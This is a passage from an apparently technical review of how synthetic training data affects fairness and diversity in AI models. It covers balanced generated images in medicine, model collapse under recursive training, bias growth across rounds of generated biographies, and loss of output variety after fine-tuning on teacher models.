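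Deliberate balancing seems to help. Accuracy differed by 4.1 points between the best and worst groups for a model trained on VariFace, a generated dataset designed to reduce demographic bias, and by 6.1 points for one trained on Vec2Face, another generated dataset. The VariFace model was also more accurate overall, which could explain part of its smaller gap. *SynthFaces* (2026) introduces a newer balanced dataset and reports more equal results across groups in face recognition and two other tasks. It also warns that the underlying generators carry demographic biases and may draw rare combinations of traits less accurately or with less variety.

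### The strongest evidence of benefit

The best case for adding generated images comes from medicine. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They kept the original mix of diagnoses in the generated images and, where the generator accepted a group label, asked for equal numbers from each group. They then tested classifiers on images like those used in training and on images from new hospitals or countries.

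| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels given to the generator | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and a demographic attribute |
| Extra unlabelled images for the generator | Yes | No | Yes, including from the new countries |
| Generated share of the classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Relative gain in main performance measure | 48.5% (new hospital) | 5.2% (new dataset) | 27.3% (familiar data) |
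| Reduction in gap between groups | 30 points (familiar hospitals) | 0.031 (men and women, new dataset) | 0.044 (men and women, new country) |

The gain from generated images of tissue slides was smaller than it looks. The best classifier, trained with both generated images and ordinary colour changes, was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour changes alone.

The other results are harder to explain away. On X-rays from the new dataset, the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. In the hardest skin test, Ktena and colleagues limited the scarcer sex to at most 100 training images. Adding generated images raised the classifier's sensitivity to three high-risk conditions, including melanoma, by 63.5% on Australian patients and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. The sex that was scarce in training was more common among these patients, so improvements for that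 group counted heavily in the overall figure.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing a model's demographic shortcuts made it fairer on data like its training data, but the fairness did not carry over to new settings.

Later work largely supports the result. Moroianu and colleagues pretrained a classifier on 565,154 generated chest X-rays and fine-tuned it on real ones. Across test sets from five institutions, its average ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones rose by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% when they mixed the real and generated images. The underdiagnosis gap, which measures how unevenly a classifier mistakes sick patients for healthy ones, fell by 19.3% on average. Their other fairness measure, the difference in ranking ability between the best- and worst-served groups, was less consistent, widening by 6.8% on one outside dataset.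 *DermDiff* (2025) also reports better results for marginalised groups when a classifier trains on both real and generated skin images.

### Why some patches work

The successful medical generators were trained on far more than 20 photographs. When Ktena and colleagues kept only 100 labelled skin images of one sex, the generator could still learn what a disease looks like from images of the other sex and from unlabelled images. Ibrahim and colleagues report that a classifier pretrained on generated scans and fine-tuned on 585 real ones beat a classifier trained on 58,499 real ones, but their generator had learned from 62,829 other real scans. A hospital with only 585 scans would need someone else to supply the generator to repeat this.

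How developers combine real and generated images also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues scored classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on a mixture of 500 real scans and 40,000 generated ones scored 0.16 on the group where it did worst. One trained first on the same generated scans and then on 585 real ones scored 0.52. Generated scans outnumbered real ones 80 to 1 in the mixture, so the real scans could do little to correct the generator's errors. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that mixing does harm when real data is this scarce, but they didn't train a classifier on the 500 real scans alone, so they can't show that it would have done better without the generated ones.

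Generating a balanced set also seems to help. When Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained on generated scans in the same proportions as the real data, average scores were about 0.12 lower than with balanced scans. The scores were also lower than with real data alone, however many real scans the team used for fine-tuning. The balanced set contained equal numbers of sick and healthy patients in every age and sex group, so it also removed any link between group and diagnosis. Removing that link may have mattered more than the number of patients from each group.

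Group labels are not always necessary, though. Ktena and colleagues narrowed the gap between men and women on X-rays with a generator that received only the diagnosis. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports smaller disparities, although only about 10% of the generated X-rays had demographic labels. A classifier that recognizes the disease better may rely less on shortcuts linked to a group.

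A balanced list of prompts also doesn't guarantee balanced images. When Ibrahim and colleagues had a separate classifier sort generated scans into five age groups, it agreed with the prompt only 33 to 37% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Either the generator often missed the requested age or the classifier could not judge it. Automatic checks meant to protect the balance can also upset it. After Moroianu and colleagues discarded the images that failed their checks, Asian patients made up 17% of the generated set instead of the intended 25%.

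Expert checks of generated images are stronger but rare. Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to examine 488 generated skin images each. The dermatologists judged half of them good enough to diagnose, and their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, close to the 54% dermatologists achieved on real images. This check tested realism after generation and did not remove bad images from the training set. The averages also cannot show whether the generator depicted diseases equally well on light and dark skin. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) describes the diagnostic accuracy of synthetic images across diverse skin features as largely unverified.

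Real test data for scarce groups is often lacking too, so Ibrahim and colleagues tried using generated scans to test classifiers trained only on real ones, with a large real test set as the reference. The generated scans estimated performance better than a small real test set for groups with fewer than 1,500 scans in that small set (average error 0.08 versus 0.18), but worse for larger groups (0.18 versus 0.07). If a developer used the same generator for both the corrective training data and the test set, and it drew a disease wrongly in one group, the corrected model would learn the mistake and score well on the test for repeating it.

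## Repeated training on generated text: bias growth and model collapse

A developer who has corrected a model with synthetic data may use the corrected model to generate data for the next correction. Any faults that one round adds to the data then carry over to the next. Researchers have studied two such faults: the loss of rare cases, which ends in model collapse, and the growth of social bias. They have different causes, and keeping the original data protects better against model collapse than against social bias.

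### Why variety disappears

In the simplest example of model collapse, the generator is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². A developer draws n numbers from it and fits a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new Gaussian then becomes the generator for the next round.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own average, x̄. Because x̄ comes from the same numbers, it lies closer to them than the true mean does, so the estimate tends to be slightly too small. The average squared distance from μ has the expected value σ², and x̄ misses μ by an expected squared distance of σ²/n. Therefore

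expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

After k rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k times the original. With n = 100, each round removes an expected 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% of the original is left after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few runs. For the same reason, 37% is too high for a typical maximum-likelihood run, where the median after 100 rounds is about 13%.

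The mean also drifts. After 100 rounds of maximum likelihood with n = 100, it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from its starting value. The final model therefore produces a narrow range of numbers around a mean that has shifted at random.

Proportions behave similarly, which matters more for social bias. Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons' biographies are about women, and that each round draws 100 new biographies using the previous round's proportions. The number of women drifts up and down until it reaches 0 or 100, where it stays. Suresh and colleagues' result implies that women disappear in 80% of runs and men in the other 20%. Women's average share across many runs remains 20%, so sampling error doesn't favour men on average, even though it usually erases the minority. Bias that grows steadily in one direction needs another cause, such as a generator that writes about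 one group too often.

Sampling error also accumulates slowly when datasets are large. Suresh and colleagues show that a word occurring λ times in the original text survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For ten rounds, this lower bound is about 10% for a word that occurred once and nearly 100% for a word that occurred 100 times. The number of rounds before a Gaussian collapses grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of samples per round.

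Collapse comes much faster when the generator favours its most probable outputs. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulated this by drawing 10,000 numbers from a Gaussian in each round. Sampling error alone would have removed only about 1% of the expected variance in 100 rounds, but with biased sampling the variance collapsed rapidly. If each generator's output had 10% less variance than its training data, 22 rounds would remove 90% of the variance, however many examples the developer drew. Generating text at a low temperature has a similar effect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) points to common loss functions as another cause, because they push a model towards the average of its data and smooth out unusual detail.

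### The 2024 experiment and the dispute over its meaning

Model collapse became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. They attribute collapse to sampling error, to models that cannot represent the true distribution, and to training procedures that fail to find the best fit.

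Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, had it continue every block of 64 tokens with 64 more, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Later models trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. When each new model also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

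The experiment's conditions were harsher than those of most training. Each round discarded all the real text, except in the runs that kept 10% of it. The models also generated text by beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but a second group cited the same chart as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that developers delete all earlier data each round. They take the disappearance of rare cases more seriously and note that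 it can disproportionately affect marginalised groups.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old data with keeping it. Their mathematical example is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input features. The first model trains on n real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². It then produces new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on those. If each round's data replaces the last, the expected error of the kth model is

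c × k, where c = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

Here c is the expected error of a model trained only on the real data. If the developer instead keeps all the data and adds each new batch to it, the expected error is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which stays below c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

When each new batch of data replaces the last, each model inherits all of its predecessor's error and adds the full effect of new noise. When batches accumulate, the kth batch makes up 1/k of the training set, so its noise moves the model 1/k as far and adds 1/k² as much to the squared error. The sum of these terms has a finite limit.

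Having more data is not enough to bound the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a developer who discards the old data but generates k times as much in round k. The error is then c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which grows slowly but without limit.

| Model in the sequence | Replace | Replace with a growing generated set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (real data only) | 1.00c | 1.00c | 1.00c |
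| Second | 2.00c | 1.50c | 1.25c |
| Tenth | 10.00c | 2.93c | 1.55c |
| Hundredth | 100.00c | 5.19c | 1.63c |

They found the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. Accumulating only generated stories, without the originals, slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset, whether or not people wrote it.

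Accumulation worked less well on images of faces, where it slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

### Where accumulation falls short

Error can increase even when it stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation adds so much synthetic data that the final model can do worse than one trained on the real data alone. In the table above, every later model has a higher error than the first.

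Accumulation also protects less well when a developer uses generated labels to decide which input variables to keep. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies methods that rank thousands of variables and discard most of them before training a model. Generated labels can change the ranking, and later models cannot use the discarded variables. Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 4,088 measures of gene activity but only 71 observations. Over successive rounds, the variables chosen by three ranking methods differed more and more from those chosen with real labels.

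Accumulation prevents this only if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables above the rest and the sample is large enough to detect the difference. Keeping a fixed share of real labels preserves some of the original signal but does not make the ranking more precise over time.

An average score can also hide losses in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* examines Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. The model improved at some of its strong skills, such as problems about money, but got worse at weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. Generating problems aimed at a model's weaknesses, then selecting those of suitable difficulty, gave better results. This method raised one Qwen model's average on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after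 training on human data. But a stronger outside model checked the answers, so the Qwen model was not learning only from itself.

The bound in linear regression applies to random noise, which partly cancels out across batches. Its main limitation for bias is that it excludes consistent skew, which doesn't cancel out. Suppose each generator adds the same skew, s, to whatever it learned from its training data. If each batch replaces the last, the hundredth training set has a skew of 99s. If equal batches accumulate, the kth training set has a skew of s × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which is about 1.9s for the tenth and 4.2s for the hundredth. This is far less than under replacement, but it has no upper limit, because the real data becomes an ever smaller share of the total.

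If each training set contains a fixed share g of newly generated data and the rest is real, the skew levels off at s × g / (1 − g), where s is the skew that each round of generation adds. That equals s when half the data is generated and 9s when 90% is. Under these assumptions, a developer worried about bias should maintain the proportion of real data, because keeping the original files is not enough.

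### What this implies for a single patch

Adding one patch to retained real data corresponds to training the second model under accumulation. If the previous model generated the patch and the patch is as large as the real dataset, the expected error in the regression example is 25% higher than with real data alone. Replacing the real data with the patch would double the error. Neither approach helps, because this generator has no outside information to add, unlike the generators that produced the successful medical images.

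One round is also far too few to cause the gradual contraction known as model collapse. With 1,000 examples, the Gaussian loses 0.1% of its expected variance in one round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the number of rounds to distinguish collapse, which builds up over several, from subliminal learning, which researchers have studied in a single round of distillation.

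A single patch can still do harm in other ways. A generator with a narrow style can reduce variety immediately, and a consistent skew is present at full strength in the first batch. A single patch can also omit very rare cases. An example that appears once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from an equally large sample drawn from the same proportions. This matters little if the developer keeps the original example, but a great deal if the patch replaces it.

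The developer's first round may also be a late round in a longer chain, because a commercial generator may have trained on text from older models that were themselves trained on text from other models. The developer usually cannot tell how many rounds came before.

### Five rounds of generated biographies

In August 2026, Proskurina and colleagues reported experiments that directly tested whether repeated training increases bias. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 real biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They then ran five rounds in which the model generated biographies and trained on them.

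The experiments used two methods to generate text. In the seeded method, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, which on average was about half of the text. In the few-shot method, it received three complete human biographies as examples and wrote a new one. The experiments also compared two training schedules. The recursive schedule kept training the same model, while the iterative schedule used the latest model to write the next dataset but always started training from the same earlier checkpoint.

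Their main measure of bias is the equal-opportunity gap. The model classifies a real biography as either the correct profession or a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers subtract the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They square the differences, average them and take the square root. A large difference in either direction therefore raises the score, and one very large difference can affect it more than several small ones.

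In the recursive seeded experiment, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over the five rounds, while perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before the usual signs of model collapse appear, an effect they call fairness collapse.

### Did bias rise before quality fell?

The fall in perplexity is poor evidence that quality did not decline. Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's training data, which after the first stage was the model's own text. Such text becomes easier to predict as it becomes more repetitive or closer to what the model already tends to write. Perplexity also fell from 16.07 to 12.01 when they trained the model repeatedly on the same human biographies. Shumailov and colleagues provide a better check because they measured perplexity on real test text.

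In the recursive seeded experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to medicine, fell from 42.14% to 32.08%. The table below also includes the few-shot experiment and the control trained only on human text. All three models train on the human biographies in the first stage, but only the control keeps training on them after that.

| Training stage | Gap: human text | Gap: seeded | Gap: few-shot | MMLU: human text | MMLU: seeded | MMLU: few-shot |
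|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14% | 42.14% | 42.14% |
| 2 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 40.31% | 41.97% | 40.55% |
| 3 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 38.19% | 39.54% | 38.80% |
| 4 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 36.29% | 35.54% | 29.23% |
| 5 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 34.57% | 33.82% | 26.85% |
| 6 | not run | 19.38 | 13.45 | not run | 32.08% | 24.63% |

The seeded results support the claim in the first generated round, when the gap rose and the MMLU score barely changed. Over the next two rounds, the gap stayed almost level while the MMLU score fell by more than six points. The largest increase in the gap came after that decline, so bias did not always grow before quality fell.

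At every stage from the second to the fifth, the seeded model's MMLU score was within two points of the score of the model trained only on human text. Most of the loss in general ability therefore probably came from repeated training on a small collection of biographies, whether human-written or generated. The generated text had a clearer effect on the gap, which was 3 to 8 points larger in the seeded model at each of these stages. The first training on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.32, but repeating that training did not raise it further.

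In the few-shot experiment, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell back to 13.45, close to where it began. It narrowed because the model got worse overall, as happened with some of the image classifiers. MMLU accuracy had fallen to about 25%, which is what guessing among four answers would give, and accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A developer who checked only the final gap would have missed the earlier rise in bias and the loss of ability.

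The effect varied by profession. In the recursive seeded experiment, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points, and its advantage for male professors grew from 22 to 31. Both changes fit familiar stereotypes. Among fashion models, however, a 21-point advantage for women in the fourth round became a 24-point advantage for men in the fifth. The first increase in the overall gap, from 13.2 to 15.8, would have been from 12.8 to 14.2 without attorneys. Proskurina and colleagues report one value per condition without error ranges, so small changes from round to round may be due to chance.

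Results also varied across other tests of bias. On SoFA, which measures how unevenly a model treats gendered versions of stereotyped statements, the score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs stereotyped sentences with slightly altered ones, the model's preference for stereotypes rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round of training on generated text but fell to 55.6% by the end.

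The iterative seeded experiment most closely resembles a single patch. The gap rose from 13.18 to 17.51 in the first generated round, while the MMLU score was almost unchanged at 42.16%. After four more rounds the gap was 17.92, having dipped to 14.15 in between. Almost all of the net increase therefore came from the first generated dataset, so a developer could have caused it without repeating the process. The paper describes the restarting checkpoint as the base model in one passage and as the model trained on human text in another, so it is unclear whether extra training contributed to the first rise.

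### Bias that moves towards the generator's own level

Repetition does not always increase bias. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2-2b-it with 50 starting instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. The model wrote five new instructions from each one, then five from each of those, and so on, reaching 6,250 in the third generation. The researchers used starting sets with three levels of gender bias. They never retrained the model, so the experiment tests repeated generation, not repeated training.

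The main measure used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. An instruction counted as biased if its embedding was much closer to the embeddings of instructions about typically male jobs than to those of instructions about typically female jobs, or the reverse. A second measure counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations.

| Starting bias | Embedding measure, start to third generation | Pronoun measure, start to third generation |
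|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 to 0.109 (+36%) | 0.200 to 0.342 (+71%) |
| Medium | 0.180 to 0.134 (−26%) | 0.467 to 0.579 (+24%) |
| High | 0.273 to 0.203 (−26%) | 0.542 to 0.535 (−1%) |

On the embedding measure, bias rose in the low-bias set and fell in the high-bias set. The study concludes that the text moves towards an equilibrium level set by the model, at about 0.11 to 0.13. The high-bias set was still well above this after three generations, so the exact level is uncertain. Bias mostly rose on the pronoun measure, which seems to contradict the result, but the two sets also moved closer together on that measure. This could mean that its equilibrium is higher than most of the starting points, though three generations are too few to tell.

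The mixture that Recasens and colleagues proposed for examples in a prompt would produce this behaviour. If each generation's output supplies the examples for the next,

new bias = (1 − α) × the generator's own level + α × previous bias

where α is the influence of the examples. When α is less than 1, each generation reduces the distance from the generator's own level, whether the starting point was above or below it.

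This means that removing bias from a patch's starting examples protects only temporarily if the generator keeps building on its own output. The patch's effect also depends on the data it joins, so the same generator could reduce bias in one dataset and increase it in another. Suppose the generator has a bias of 0.12 and produces half of the training data. By the mixture formula, real data with a bias of 0.27 would improve to about 0.20, while real data at 0.08 would worsen to 0.10. If the generator also trains on its own output, as in the biography experiments, its bias may change too.

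### Swapping genders in the prompts

The Gemma study tested several ways to change the outcome. The most successful was gender-swapped augmentation, which pairs each gendered prompt with its opposite (for example, a prompt about a female engineer with one about a male engineer). The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict gender associations from the instructions' embeddings, and measured the difference between the probabilities it gave to male and female.

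| Method | Low starting bias | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Gender-swapped prompts | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Removing strongly stereotyped instructions | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Adding neutral instructions | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Swapping reduced the average by 91%, but by only 32% for the set with high starting bias. Adding a similar number of neutral instructions did not help, so swapping's benefit did not come simply from more data. Removing stereotyped instructions nearly doubled the score for the medium set, possibly because it upset the balance between men and women.

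The classifier's score is a questionable measure of stereotyping. Without any remedy, the set that started with the least bias scored highest and the set that started with the most scored lowest. The score may mainly reflect whether male and female associations are equally common, which swapping corrects almost by design. On the embedding measure, swapping produced higher bias than leaving the prompts alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

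Swapping the prompts, like the masking that Li and colleagues tried, does not stop the generator from writing differently about men and women. To know whether the stereotype had gone, a developer would need to compare the content of the paired texts and then test a student model trained on them.

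## Loss of variety after training on one or two teacher models

A student model can lose much of its variety in a single round of training on a narrow generator's output, without the many rounds that lead to model collapse. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced such a loss through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage.

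### Three routes from one base model

All the models have 7 billion parameters and start from the same base model. The Think version learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data was about 2.3 million examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples came from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both versions then went through preference training and reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for answers that pass an automatic check. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

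Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to creative writing and contested social questions. Their main measure converts each final answer to an embedding and averages the distance between all pairs. A value of 0 means the answers all have the same meaning, and a value near 1 means they have little in common. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

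| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% | skipped |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety came in SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal in preference training. The Instruct column doesn't show that Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT. The broader data therefore raised variety from 38% to 62%, but preference training then removed most of that gain, and both versions ended up about equally narrow.

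The reasoning format does not seem to cause the loss of variety. When the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning, variety barely changed on most tasks, so they conclude that the loss is in the weights. Summarisation is an exception. In summaries of Reddit posts, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse, beating the reference summary 13% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the extra variety may just be error.

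### Why imitation narrows a student

If q is the teacher's distribution over possible answers and p is the student's, the student's expected loss in SFT is

loss = H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which is low when the teacher gives a few answers most of the time. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Training can't change H(q), so it lowers the loss by reducing D. D reaches zero when the student matches the teacher's distribution exactly, even if that distribution is narrow.

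Preference training then reweights whatever the student has learned. In its standard form, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how far the student may move.

In an invented example, a base model sets its stories in a forest, at sea, in a city or in a desert, each 25% of the time. Each teacher uses its most common setting 91% of the time and each of the others 3%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the effective number of answers. The last step in the table assumes that the reward multiplies the weight of forest settings by four.

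| Student | Forest | Sea | City | Desert | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.00 |
| SFT on two teachers that both prefer forests | 91% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1.20 |
| The same student after preference training | 97.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.05 |
| SFT on one teacher that prefers forests and one that prefers the sea | 47% | 47% | 3% | 3% | 2.25 |
| The same student after preference training | 78.0% | 19.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.55 |

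Preference training reduces the second student's variety more because that student had more left when that training began. Karouzos and colleagues explain the difference between Think and Instruct in much the same way.

A student that closely imitates a narrow teacher also becomes narrow. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the matching probabilities of teacher and student differ by at most the square root of D. If D is 0.01, a student of the teachers that favor forests can have at most about 1.4 effective answers.

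The same result means that SFT on varied data can make a model's output more varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three large surveys. Before this fine-tuning, repetition in three of the models' answers was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as frequent as in the survey data. With enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is riskier. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes lost variety to students neglecting rare patterns in the training data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining, so a student's output can end up less varied than the data used to correct it.

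*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of narrow data directly. It used stories written by GPT-4o-mini to build training sets of about 200,000 stories each, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, students trained on a wider range of topics wrote stories on a wider range of topics. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the training stories, so a single teacher can supply fairly broad data if the developer controls what it writes about.

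Springer and colleagues also compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As model size increased, stories became more varied among the base models but less varied among the instruction-tuned ones. They suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer viewpoints

Some narrowing is an improvement, because a base model that gives 16 different answers to a sum is wrong at least 15 times. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among the correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained among correct answers, so most of it came from removing wrong programs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows format instructions, 83% remained. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Think's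 variety fell from 0.172 to 0.051 among all answers and from 0.135 to 0.050 among correct ones, so most of the loss was in valid ways of writing a solution.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved only 14% of those problems in 16 attempts. Its correct programs therefore come from a few problems, probably the easier ones.

This method cannot be used on questions without a correct answer, where the loss of viewpoints matters most. Karouzos and colleagues included PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics, but the measures give conflicting results on it.

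| Measure on PRISM | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of word sequences | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| Effective number of different answers, out of 16 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The number of distinct phrases tripled, but the models were mostly rewording the same answer. Both measures of variety in meaning fell steeply, though they use the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

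The contradiction score comes from a model that classifies whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement, as they still did among Think's answers. Those answers may have represented different positions, or Think may have been inconsistent, and the score doesn't show which.

None of the four measures can identify which viewpoints disappeared. A model could write 16 quite different essays that all take one political side, or 16 similar ones that split between yes and no. To identify the missing viewpoints, a developer would have to label the position each answer takes and compare the mix with the positions people hold.

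Creative writing also has no correct answer, and the loss of variety there has to be weighed against quality. The average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for both Think and Instruct, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### How much comes from the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn their favourite answers in pretraining, and that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens them. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the answer format but avoided the five test topics and the images models usually use for those topics.

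The model still used some images far more often than others. When the researchers updated all its weights, it compared time to a river in 57% of its metaphors about time. In separate tests, they then added one example metaphor for each topic. An example that used the model's most common image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The model never used the image from an example that compared time to a sandwich.

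Base models showed similar preferences without any fine-tuning. They produced fairly varied images when simply asked to complete a metaphor, but putting an assistant-like phrase, "Sure! Happy to help.", in front was enough to bring out a favourite. Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of cases, and the Olmo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data, so they can't say where the favourites came from or whether text written by earlier models contributed.

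However, these experiments do not rule out the teacher as a cause of lost variety. The model learned the sandwich metaphor once it appeared five to seven times among roughly a thousand examples, and a teacher may repeat a habit thousands of times in a patch. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test broad changes to the fine-tuning data. They also studied only metaphors, on five topics, and fine-tuned only one base model.

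Olmo's Think and Instruct models share a base model, so the base model alone cannot explain why one kept 38% of its variety after SFT and the other 62%. But their training data differed in prompts and format as well as in teachers, and Instruct had already been through Think's SFT. Karouzos and colleagues also had no version trained on human answers to the same prompts, which would be the matched control for the teacher's influence. Their results therefore can't show how much of the loss was due to the number of teachers.

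RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence against the base-model explanation. Those models kept almost all their variety through reinforcement learning, but they had no SFT to teach them an assistant's style, which brought out the favourites in the metaphor tests. They were also much less capable, solving 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

The topic experiment by Springer and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the fine-tuning data matter, because the base model, generator and dataset size stayed the same. It is consistent with the metaphor results if pretraining supplies the favourites and the fine-tuning data determine how strongly the student concentrates on them.

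### When a model is its own teacher

A student model can also lose variety without an outside teacher. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a method in which a model answers a question several times and a copy of it reads one of the correct answers. The copy then assigns probabilities to every token of the model's attempts, and the model trains towards those probabilities. They used multiple-choice science questions to compare this method with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness.

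| Model and training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

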